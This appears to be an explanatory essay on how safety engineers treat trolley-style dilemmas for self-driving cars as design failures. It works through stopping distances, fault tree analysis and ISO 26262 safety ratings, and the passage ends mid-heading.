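# How safety engineering treats dilemmas as design failures, and what that means for testing AI

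## Forced choices and the engineer's objection to them

A forced choice, or dilemma, is a situation in which every available option causes serious harm and the choice determines who suffers it. Philosophers invent such situations to find out what people believe about killing and rescue. In the 2010s, technology writers applied them to self-driving cars. Researchers have since built them for AI agents, in test scenarios that close off the harmless ways to reach a goal. Safety engineers tend to respond by asking how the machine came to have only harmful options, and which of the causes a designer can remove.

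### A car, a child and a wall

Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described a simple dilemma for cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). An autonomous car is carrying you along a single-lane mountain road and is fast approaching a narrow tunnel when a child tries to run across, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar asked what the car should do and who has the authority to decide. He argued that this is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and that a manufacturer should not normally impose an answer, just as doctors may not normally impose treatment on a patient who is able to choose.

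An engineer reading the same story asks why the car was going too fast to stop on a road where somebody might step out. Carleton University's *Should your driverless car kill you* (2015) retells the story and stipulates that the car cannot brake in time. The engineer sees a defect in this condition, which the philosopher uses only to set the scene.

A car's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. Suppose a delay of half a second, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, and a child who falls 15 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it hits the child at roughly 32 km/h. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres and stops 6 metres short of the child. Below about 41 km/h, Millar's question never comes up, because braking harms nobody.

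In the published roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers remarked that new drivers learn to slow down when turning into a narrow street, where a sudden obstacle might be unavoidable. He described the skill as recognising "upstream decision points", which come earlier in the chain of causes, before only bad options remain. *Disarming the Trolley Problem* (Johansson and Nilsson, 2016) made the same idea a design requirement by requiring the car to estimate its own ability to handle surprises and adapt its driving to that estimate.

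### The trolley problem and its move to the road

The tunnel case descends from a thought experiment unrelated to vehicle design. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track where it will kill five workmen and one where it will kill one. Foot compared this driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent person. Most people accept steering toward the one workman but are appalled by the framing, though each trades one life for five, and Foot wanted to know why. Foot considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that they may not aim at. But Foot came to prefer the explanation that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to bring aid. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley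 Problem*, made the puzzle harder by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would merely be letting five people die by doing nothing. Thomson asked why the bystander may divert the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients.

Both philosophers fixed the outcomes to isolate a moral difference. Foot acknowledged that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. Writers on self-driving cars kept the fixed outcomes and turned the puzzle into a problem of specifying what the car should do. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) collects several of these scenarios. In one, the car must strike either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. In others, a school bus brakes suddenly in a tunnel, a tree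 falls across the road, or a heavy truck leaves its lane and comes head-on.

Thomson's story starts with a broken part, since the driver steps on the brakes and they do not work, but most of the later cases in Davnall's collection never mention braking. Davnall advised against assuming that the brakes have failed, because brake failures on modern vehicles are rare and seldom unpredictable, and a self-driving car can monitor its brakes and require servicing. The Moral Machine, an online survey that put car dilemmas to millions of people, did use brake failure. An example in the textbook section *Social Impact* opens with "sudden brake failure". Whether the brakes failed matters to an engineer because a car with failed brakes and a sound car driving too fast for the view ahead may end up in front of the same child but need different fixes.

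### The vocabulary of hazard and risk

Engineers have terms for the stages between a sound design and an injured child. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. On the mountain road, the hazard is a car heading for the tunnel too fast to stop within the visible clear stretch of road. The hazard exists whenever a car approaches this way, whether or not a child is there. Usage varies between industries, which affects what counts as a hazard. *ISO 26262 용어*, a glossary of terms from the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A car that takes the bend too fast without any malfunction falls outside that definition.

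A *fault* is a defect in a part or in the design, such as a cracked brake hose or a speed planner that aims for the posted limit even when the view ahead is short. A *failure* is the loss of a required function, which a fault can cause. The hose may stay cracked for months before the brakes fail, which leaves time for an inspection to find the crack.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends partly on *exposure*, which is how often the system meets the situation in real use, such as how many times a year cars approach that tunnel with somebody near the lane. A fence along the road lowers exposure. Driving at 30 km/h lowers both the chance of a collision and its severity. The *residual risk* is what remains after all protective measures, for instance the risk that a child slides down the bank two metres in front of the bumper. Standards accept some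 residual risk. ISO 26262 sets requirements to avoid "unreasonable residual risk", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. The UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These rules similarly require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, UN News (2026) reported.

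A *safe state* is a condition the system can fall back to without unreasonable risk, such as a controlled stop. Stopping in a lay-by before the tunnel probably qualifies, but stopping in the unlit lane inside it may not. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to operate. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, lists what manufacturers must specify, including geographic limits, road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A manufacturer could leave single-lane mountain roads out of the domain. The car would then have to decline the route or reach a safe state before the road narrows.

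### The order of safeguards

Engineers also rank the available measures. The usual order is to remove the hazard if possible, then reduce it, then add protective devices, and only then rely on procedures or somebody's judgement in the emergency. One of the clearest statements of this order came from the chemical industry, in a 1977 lecture by Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI, titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz asked whether plants needed their large stocks of dangerous material at all, before anyone discussed how to guard them. Dennis Hendershot, in an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), traces the approach now known as inherently safer design to that lecture.

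In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, killing thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate, made in one step of production and used up in a later one, and the plant stored it for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used it up as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. No alarm or evacuation plan could have reduced the danger as much, and with a leak that small, no one would have had to decide which district to warn first.

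The ranking follows from how each kind of safeguard fails. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz compared protections against fire. A water spray must be turned on, by a person or a device, and its valves may not open. Fire insulation works unattended, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew may remove it and not put it back. A non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire. On the mountain road, a route that keeps cars and children apart corresponds to the non-flammable material. A lower speed reduces the hazard, and automatic emergency braking is a protective device. An instruction about whom to hit comes last and applies in the half second when everything else has failed.

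Kletz called these suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and their limits apply to cars too. Hendershot gives the example of petrol, which nobody can make non-flammable because it has to burn to work as fuel. A car likewise has to move to be useful, so designers can reduce the hazard its speed creates but not remove it. Hendershot adds that reducing one hazard may increase another. A car that crawls through every bend, for example, is more likely to be hit from behind.

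### Four claims inside one objection

The best-known statement of the engineer's view came in August 2016 from Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project. Asked about trolley dilemmas, he said that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'", as quoted in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'*. Chatham said the project's cars had never had to pick between a baby stroller and a grandmother. He added that such a situation would usually mean somebody had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, and that an engineer who wants to save lives should work on keeping the car out of that situation.

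People who repeat this objection often treat four claims as one: that forced choices are rare, that most have earlier causes someone could have removed, that effort is better spent on those causes, and that cars need no rule for the cases that remain. Chatham made the first three. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and doubt another.

Chatham's evidence that forced choices are rare was that none had turned up in what Techdirt describes as millions of automated miles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if no event occurs in N miles, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/N per mile. Three million miles without a forced choice would therefore leave open a rate of one per million miles. The Straits Times cites a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, that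 rate would produce 150,000 forced choices annually. The true figure is surely far lower, but three million miles are too few to establish that.

Kuipers gave a different reason to think dilemmas are rare. A car's perception is uncertain, and very few of the situations compatible with its sensor data contain exactly two outcomes, both deadly. This argument is persuasive for the philosophers' tidy dilemma but applies less to ordinary driving, where Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, sees a weaker form of the same trade-off. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan points out that a car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can shift risk between cyclists and passengers. These choices distribute risk among people on every trip, however rare dilemmas are, but they are not forced choices, since most of the time nobody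 gets hurt.

To find out whether most forced choices have removable causes, investigators have to work backwards from actual cases, for example with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that can produce an unwanted event. A single well-chosen example is little evidence either way. In Millar's tunnel case, a lower speed would remove the dilemma. The case of a truck that swerves into the oncoming lane is harder, because the removable cause may be the truck, its driver or the missing barrier between the lanes, none of which the car's programmers control.

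The claim about effort is comparative, so testing it would require comparing the harm prevented per hour or per dollar on each side. The engineer Philip Koopman said in the roundtable that the trolley problem has distracted attention from more pressing matters, such as who decides when a car is ready for public roads. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued similarly that a self-driving car makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and that what designers tell it to value along the way matters more than a single fatal moment. Both are probably right about the relative importance of these problems. But neither measured the trade-off, and it may be mild, because philosophers who stop writing about trolleys don't then take up safety engineering.

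The claim that no rule is necessary does not follow from the other three. Rare events still happen in a large fleet, "most" does not mean all, and a low-priority problem still has to be addressed. Supporting the claim would require showing that no forced choices remain after prevention, or that anything the car might do in them is acceptable. The engineers' own concept of residual risk rules out the first. Johansson and Nilsson claim in their subtitle that self-driving cars "do not Need to Choose Whom to Kill", but in their abstract they argue only that the remaining risk can be as low as other risks already accepted in vehicles. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, accepts the same premise, that cars cannot be completely safe, but concludes that somebody has to program them for crashes. Official ethics bodies have also written rules on the subject.

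Chatham's answer is itself such a rule. Chatham explained that a car has the most certain information about what lies directly ahead and controls braking more precisely than swerving. Davnall defends straight-line braking in single-vehicle crashes on grounds of tyre grip and risk. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds for a similar rule, that a car should not swerve if doing so puts others at risk. These arguments address whom the car may endanger, as they must, because braking in a straight line also determines who gets hurt. In Millar's tunnel, a car that starts braking at 50 km/h, 15 metres from the child, spares the passenger but hits the child at 32 km/h.

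## Tracing a forced choice back through a fault tree

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event. Engineers put the event at the top of a diagram, write its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and stop at events that they can fix or whose probability they can estimate. For a self-driving car, this replaces the general remark that somebody made a mistake a few seconds earlier with a list of specific mistakes. If engineers attach probabilities to the events, they can also roughly estimate how much removing each mistake would help.

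### Origins in missile safety

The method comes from the American nuclear missile programme of the early 1960s. The US Air Force required an estimate of how likely a Minuteman missile was to launch by accident. Engineers had no accidental launches to count, so they had to build the estimate from the failure rates of parts. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credits the idea to a safety study that Bell Telephone Laboratories had completed in September 1962. Boeing wanted to estimate the probability of an accidental launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections.

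Boeing later adapted the technique to aircraft, and the nuclear and chemical industries also adopted it. NASA was slower to do so. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, which discouraged NASA from similar calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. An international standard, IEC 61025, now sets out the method, and many safety frameworks require it, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*.

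### The top event and the gates

The event at the top of the diagram is called the *top event*, and its wording determines what the analysis can find. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that a top event which is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. "The car injures someone" is too general for a study of dilemmas, because it includes every crash in which the car had a harmless option and failed to take it. "The car must choose between a child and a wall" is too specific. A workable top event is "every path open to the car injures someone".

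Two kinds of *gate* connect an event to its causes. An event above an AND gate happens only if all its causes occur together. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Any one cause is enough for an event above an OR gate. For example, a valve may be shut because it broke, because somebody left it shut after a test, or because a test is under way. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, uses an OR gate if a cause would bring about the next event up by itself. Otherwise, the analyst works out what else is necessary and uses an AND gate.

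Analysts take one small step at a time, which Vesely and colleagues call the "Think Small" rule. They illustrate it with a chain of devices that pass on a signal. If the last device gives no output, a hasty analyst records "no input" as the cause and misses the case in which the input arrived but the device failed.

The immediate cause of the car's top event is that every option would hurt somebody. The car can brake in its lane or steer to one side. Braking hurts somebody if a person is inside the stopping distance and the car reaches them fast enough to injure them. Steering aside hurts somebody if there is no clear path. The top event therefore sits above an AND gate with these three conditions as inputs. If any of them is absent, the car has an option that hurts nobody.

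The handbooks use "fault" more broadly than engineers who reserve the word for a defect. Vesely and colleagues describe a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command too early. Nothing in the mechanism failed, but they still count the event as a fault and put it in the tree. Similarly, if a car is obeying a 50 km/h speed limit on a street where people step out from behind vans, an analyst can enter its speed as a cause even though every part of the car works.

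### From stopping distance to causes

Physics determines which gates belong under "a person inside the stopping distance". In the tunnel example, a car that braked at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needed about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h.

If a person is closer than the stopping distance but the brakes start to act before the car reaches them, the car hits them at √(v² − 2a(d − vt)), where v is its initial speed, t the delay before braking, a the deceleration and d the initial distance to the person.

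The same calculations give the effect of two common problems. In this example, late detection doubles the delay to a full second, and weak braking, from worn brakes or a wet road, cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s². The child is 15 metres ahead in every case.

| State of the car | From 50 km/h | From 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detection, good braking | Hits at 32 km/h | Stops after 9.1 m |
| Late detection | Hits at 48 km/h | Stops after 13.3 m |
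| Weak braking | Hits at 41 km/h | Stops after 12.8 m |
| Late detection and weak braking | Hits at 49 km/h | Hits at 14 km/h |

At 50 km/h the car hits the child even when everything works. At 30 km/h the car still stops in time if it either detects the child late or brakes weakly, but it hits the child if both happen. Speed therefore goes under an OR gate as a sufficient cause, while late detection and weak braking go together under a separate AND gate.

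A lower speed doesn't always prevent a collision. If a parked van or a bend hides the child until the gap is 8 metres, a car doing 30 km/h still hits the child at about 14 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h has barely begun to brake and hits at 48 km/h. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance d is √(a²t² + 2ad) − at, or about 28 km/h for a gap of 8 metres and 56 km/h for 25 metres. A designer could use this formula to limit the car's speed, with d as the distance to the nearest place from which someone might emerge.

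The whole tree then looks like this, with a letter for each *basic event*, meaning an event that the analyst does not break down further:

- Every path open to the car injures someone. This needs all of the following:
  - A person is inside the stopping distance. This needs P, that someone enters the lane ahead, and at least one of these:
    - S: the car is doing 50 km/h where 30 would have let it stop.
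    - H: a van or bend hides the person until even 30 km/h is too fast.
    - L and W together: detection is late and braking is weak.
  - There is no clear path aside. This needs both of these:
    - X: steering left would injure someone.
    - Y: steering right would injure someone.
  - I: the car reaches the person at an injurious speed.

Road layout affects several parts of the tree. Parking bays beside a crossing contribute to H, and a wall at the edge of the lane contributes to X or Y. An empty pavement or a hedge doesn't count as blocked, because steering there might break a traffic rule or damage a headlamp without hurting anyone. A gap counts as blocked if the car can't reach it without losing grip.

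### Minimal cut sets

A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that produces the top event, and it is *minimal* if every event in it is necessary. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by writing the tree as an equation, with multiplication for AND and addition for OR, and expanding it. The car's tree is P × (S + H + LW) × XY × I, which expands to PSXYI + PHXYI + PLWXYI. The forced choice therefore has three minimal cut sets, two with five events and one with six.

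Real systems have many more cut sets. Vesely and colleagues work through a pressure tank with a pump, a timer and a few switches, and even this has 29 minimal cut sets, five of which contain a single event. Any one of those five events is enough to cause the failure, so designers look for single-event sets first. The size of a set also gives a rough idea of its probability. If the events are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the probability is one in a thousand for a set of one, one in a million for a set of two, and one in a billion for a set of three.

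Inverting the tree gives sets of events, and preventing every event in any one set prevents the forced choice. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest calling these "minimal prevention sets". In the car's tree, it is enough to keep people out of the lane, keep one side of the car clear, or make sure that any impact is harmless. An engineer who can do none of those has to prevent S, H, and either L or W. Lowering the speed alone removes only one of the three routes.

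A philosopher's dilemma corresponds to one complete cut set in which every event is fixed as true. In Millar's tunnel story, the child, the speed and the walls on both sides are all given. Fault tree analysts also fix some things, and they are just as strict about lucky malfunctions. Under what Vesely and colleagues call the "No Miracles" rule, an analyst may not assume that one will interrupt the sequence. If an engine that runs normally carries the car towards the child, the analyst may not rely on it stalling. Unlike the philosophers, though, analysts list the other events in the set to look for one that somebody can remove.

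### Putting numbers on the tree

The figures in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that a car driving at 50 km/h finds a person inside its stopping distance once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Suppose there is no clear path aside in one such case in five, and that the impact would be injurious in half of those. The rate of forced choices is then

10⁻⁴ per hour × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

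or one in 100,000 hours of driving. At 30 km/h the stopping distance is shorter, so suppose the first factor falls to 2×10⁻⁵ per hour. Impacts are also gentler, so suppose the last factor falls to 0.1. The chance of a blocked side stays the same. The result is

2×10⁻⁵ per hour × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4×10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is 25 times less, or one forced choice in 2.5 million hours.

The first factor is the rate at which something begins, and the others are the probabilities that certain conditions hold when it does. Multiplying three hourly rates would give an answer in units of "per hour cubed", which isn't a frequency. The theory for calculating how often a top event occurs came almost ten years after the original technique, according to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, which credits it to Vesely, the lead writer of the 1981 handbook.

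In the handbook's general formula, a combination of causes occurs when the last cause arrives while all the others are present. Any of them can arrive last, so the formula adds up one term for each cause, and each term contains exactly one rate. For the car, the term in which the child appears last dominates. A cyclist could also draw alongside and block the escape route after the child has appeared, but this adds little because the child is inside the stopping distance for only a second or two before the car stops or hits the child.

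The second and third factors are also conditional. The 0.2 is the chance of having no clear path *given* that a person is inside the stopping distance, and the 0.5 is the chance of an injurious speed given both. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the same structure for a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. Their factors are the chance that a leak occurs, the chance that it is large enough to explode given that it occurred, and the chance that it reaches an ignition source given both. With factors defined this way, multiplication is correct however closely the events are connected, and the errors come from the numbers people put in.

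The factor of 25 is also somewhat doubtful, because it assumes a fivefold drop in the number of people who step out inside the stopping distance. If people stepped into the road at random times and places, that number would fall only in proportion to the distance, by a factor of about 2.3, and the overall improvement would be about 11 times. A fivefold drop requires four in five of them to appear more than 9 metres ahead, which is plausible if people seldom step out right in front of a car. A car at 30 km/h also takes longer to make the same journey, so 25 times fewer forced choices per hour means 15 times fewer per kilometre.

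Uncertainty of this size is normal in fault tree analysis. Vesely and colleagues expect to get failure rates right only to the nearest power of ten: "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)". Functional safety standards use hazard ratings and target failure rates to address the separate question of whether 10⁻⁵ per hour is low enough.

### Ranking the causes

Once the events in the tree have probabilities, analysts can rank the causes with *importance measures*. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe four. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing it. Risk reduction worth is how far the top event's probability would fall if the event never happened, and risk achievement worth is how far it would rise if the event were certain. Birnbaum's measure is the difference between the top event's probability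 when the event is certain and its probability when the event never happens.

In the calculation for 50 km/h, "no clear path aside" appears in every cut set, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 100%. If a clear path always existed, the rate of forced choices would fall from 10⁻⁵ per hour to zero. If one never existed, the rate would rise fivefold to 5×10⁻⁵ per hour. Birnbaum's measure is the difference between these two extremes, 5×10⁻⁵ per hour. By all these measures, the lack of a clear path is a leading cause, but a carmaker can do little about it, because most of what blocks the side of a street is walls, parked vehicles and other people. The measures rank causes only by their effect on the top event, not by who could change them or what that would cost.

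The maker controls speed more directly than any other cause. Driving at 30 km/h removes 80% of the cases in the first factor but cuts forced choices by 96%, because lower speed also makes the remaining impacts less severe. Speed therefore affects two of the three inputs to the top gate. This is the best reason in the tree to address speed first, and it holds even if the individual figures are off by a factor of two.

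Brake failure ranks low on one measure and high on another. It is rare in modern vehicles, as Davnall pointed out, so it contributes very little to the total. Its risk achievement worth is high, though, because a car certain to have no brakes would meet a dilemma almost whenever someone appeared ahead and the sides were blocked. That high worth is a reason to keep inspecting the brakes and to keep a second hydraulic circuit, but the low contribution makes brake failure a poor choice for the typical origin of a forced choice, as in the Moral Machine's example.

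Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. The contributions of different groups of causes often differed by a factor of ten or more, so rough data were enough to rank them. No published count shows that forced choices on the road follow the same pattern, but if they do, a few upstream changes would remove most of them.

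### When causes arrive together

Multiplying average figures gives the wrong answer when the same circumstance raises several of them at once. On a busy street, for example, more people step into the road, and crowds, cyclists and parked vans fill the space on either side.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car spends one hour in five on busy streets. There, a person appears inside its stopping distance 4.2×10⁻⁴ times per hour, and the car has no clear path in 60% of those cases. On quiet streets the figures are 2×10⁻⁵ per hour and 10%. Averaged over all driving hours, these equal the 10⁻⁴ and 0.2 of the earlier calculation. Multiplying those averages gave 10⁻⁵ forced choices per hour, but calculating the rate for each kind of street separately and then combining them gives 2.6×10⁻⁵. About 97% of these happen on busy streets. Slower traffic there may make injurious speeds less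 common, which would lower the total rate.

Engineers call the most serious version of this problem a *common cause failure*, in which one cause disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three identical components, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from something the components share, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the chance of losing all three becomes one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

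The car at 30 km/h looked safe in the table because it could tolerate either late detection or weak braking alone, and the two were assumed to be separate problems. Heavy rain can cause both by obscuring the cameras and making the road slippery. When it does, "rain" replaces L and W, and the six-event cut set shrinks to five. If each problem occurred in one hour in a hundred, the two would coincide in one hour in 10,000 if they were independent, but in one hour in a hundred if rain caused both every time.

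A car that detects rain can slow down further. Boeing's aircraft guide describes a similar case, a landing on a slippery runway in a crosswind with a failed antiskid unit. If an engine fails at the critical moment, the pilot cannot correct the swerve, whereas a pilot who had lost the engine before touchdown would have planned the approach around it and been more careful about the runway. The same faults are less dangerous when someone learns of them early, but a tree that lists the faults without their order doesn't show this.

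Because of the independence problem, Vesely and colleagues conclude that when every cut set contains two or more events, a calculated probability may be far too low, so it is useful for comparing designs but not as a forecast. In the street example, treating the two kinds of street separately multiplies the result for each speed by 2.6. An error of that size makes the absolute figure useless as a promise to the public, but the slower car still comes out 25 times better, so long as slowing down helps equally on both kinds of street.

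### What the tree leaves out

Vesely and colleagues stress that the analyst chooses the boundary of every analysis. A parked van that hides a child is an external condition in a car maker's tree, but the parking bay is a reversible design decision in a city council's tree for the same street. A tree can therefore show that a dilemma had a removable cause without showing that the car maker could have removed it. The car maker could still treat parked vans as Boeing treats bad weather, as a condition that the designer cannot prevent but can look up in advance and design for.

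Some dilemmas don't fit the tree. Its first branch is valid only if stopping in time prevents harm. That is true for a child in the road, but a heavy truck that crosses the centre line will still hit a stopped car in its path. The analyst would need another branch for oncoming vehicles. Lower speed would reduce the force of the crash but would not often remove the forced choice.

Analysts can add that branch because somebody thought of it. Vesely and colleagues say that a tree covers only the faults the analyst finds most credible. NASA's ground rules generally also exclude conditions beyond those the system was designed for. They generally exclude "errors of commission" too, in which an operator does something unforeseen, because the list of such actions would be almost endless. These omissions are easier to defend for a spacecraft with a trained crew than for a car on a public street, where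 most of the people who affect the outcome have no training with the system and follow no procedure. Engineers can look for some of the missing causes with other methods, such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which examines unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

Stamatelatos and colleagues call calculated probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" because they generally mean the analyst has overlooked a likelier way for the event to happen. They advise checking the tree against recorded failures and asking why any are missing. If a car company calculated one forced choice in a billion hours, its tree would probably have left out a more common cause.

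The tree doesn't include the extra travel time from driving more slowly. A 10-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and 20 minutes at 30 km/h. On the invented figures for busy streets, slowing down would add about 5,700 hours of travel for each forced choice avoided. On the quiet streets it would add more than 700,000 hours for each one, because forced choices are so rare there. These figures make slowing down look worse than it is, since it also prevents ordinary injuries, which are far more numerous. But they still support slowing down where people are likely to step out, rather than driving slowly everywhere.

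Someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable in exchange for safety, and a lower speed mostly delays passengers while mostly protecting pedestrians. A designer who sets the speed in advance is therefore still dividing delay and risk between people, but at a point when it is still possible that no one will be harmed.

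## What functional safety standards require

A fault tree shows which causes contribute most to an unwanted event, but not how rare the event has to be. For electrical and electronic systems, functional safety standards set that limit. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in these systems. Engineers use the standards to rate each hazard, and higher ratings bring stricter design requirements. Loss of braking, a common premise of published car dilemmas, gets the highest rating.

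### The standards and their legal force

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the general standard from which committees derive industry-specific versions. Its current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). Among other changes, the new edition clarifies how AI software fits into the standard's scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

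ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, first appeared in 2011, and the current edition dates from 2018. A working group has drafted a third edition, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL did not expect the third edition before 2027.

Neither standard is a law, but ignoring them is legally risky. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that manufacturers in the EU are liable for damage from defective products even if they did nothing wrong. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the manufacturer can prove that the technology of the time could not have revealed or prevented the defect. ISO 26262 serves as the description of that technology for functional safety. In the United States, a manufacturer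 that followed the industry's best practice has a stronger defence in court.

Brakes also have their own laws. Schrade (2024), in *Safety Concepts for future Electromechanical Brake Systems*, compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and India. European, Chinese and Indian rules require two independent brake circuits, each acting on at least two wheels. The strictest rules in the four markets require a car with no faults to brake at more than 6.43 m/s², and a car that has lost one circuit to brake at more than 2.6 m/s². Canada requires the full 6.43 m/s² after any single electrical or electronic failure.

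### From a function to an integrity level

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) is a report for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. It applies the early stages of ISO 26262 to an ordinary hydraulic brake system with antilock brakes, traction control and stability control.

The process starts by defining the *item*, the system under analysis, including its functions and boundary. Becker and colleagues included the pedal, the control module, the sensors and the device that adjusts brake pressure. They treated the steering and engine control as neighbouring systems that exchange signals with the brakes.

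Engineers then look for hazards. One method is to take each function and ask what would happen if it were lost, too strong, too weak, badly timed, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. Unrequested braking, for example, is a hazard because a car that suddenly stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Becker and colleagues identified nine hazards for the whole vehicle.

Next, the analysts combine each hazard with the driving situations in which it might occur. Becker and colleagues used 201 of these, which differed in speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. ISO 26262 requires three ratings for each combination:

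- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- *Exposure* runs from E0, for situations that almost never arise, to E4, for common ones.
- *Controllability* runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it or can't avoid it at all.

The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D. Schildbach's shortcut for the standard's lookup table is to add the three ratings. A total of 10, the maximum, gives ASIL D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

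Analysts rate how bad a malfunction would be before they know how likely it is, and the result determines how unlikely the engineers have to make it. The ratings don't include the probability of the malfunction, since exposure covers only the driving situation.

An error in the rating carries through to the design. Schrade cites the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic system could push its nose down. In the aviation equivalent of this assessment, analysts wrongly concluded that a malfunction would have little effect on safety. Boeing therefore let the system rely on a single sensor, and false readings led to fatal crashes.

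### Loss of braking at city speed

Suppose a driver brakes hard at 50 km/h in heavy traffic, with a few pedestrians nearby, and the brakes do not respond. Becker and colleagues rated loss of control over the car's forward motion in this kind of situation, at speeds between 40 and 100 km/h. They chose S3 because somebody could die, E4 because drivers are often in that situation, and C3 because a driver without brakes can do little. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

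ISO 26262 assigns each hazard the worst level found in any situation, so the brakes need a level D design even if losing them at walking pace would do little damage. Analysts then derive a *safety goal* from the hazard, in this case to prevent insufficient or lost braking in all operating conditions. Becker and colleagues derived eight such goals for the brake system and 198 detailed requirements for its parts, such as checks on sensor readings and warnings to the driver.

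Some requirements concern safe states. For example, if the brake control module fails, a conventional car can switch off all its electronic brake functions and light a warning lamp. The driver's foot still pushes fluid to the wheels, so the car can stop, though without antilock brakes or stability control.

A self-driving car with nobody at the pedal can't use that safe state. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was developed around functions that engineers can make safe by switching them off, whereas an automated car has to keep working after a fault, so it needs a second way to brake without human help. Automation also generally raises the controllability rating to C3, because a passenger who can't drive can't control the car. As a result, more hazards reach the upper levels.

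If two independent systems can each achieve a safety goal, ISO 26262 allows engineers to design each to a lower safety level. Schrade considered fully electric brakes backed up by a parking brake that can slow a moving car, or by a motor that brakes by recovering energy. The main brakes can be designed to a lower level only if no single event can disable both them and the backup. Schrade cites the Fukushima nuclear plant as a warning. It had six external power supplies, backup diesel generators and batteries, but the 2011 earthquake cut all the external supplies, and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators and batteries in the basement.

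### The hardware target

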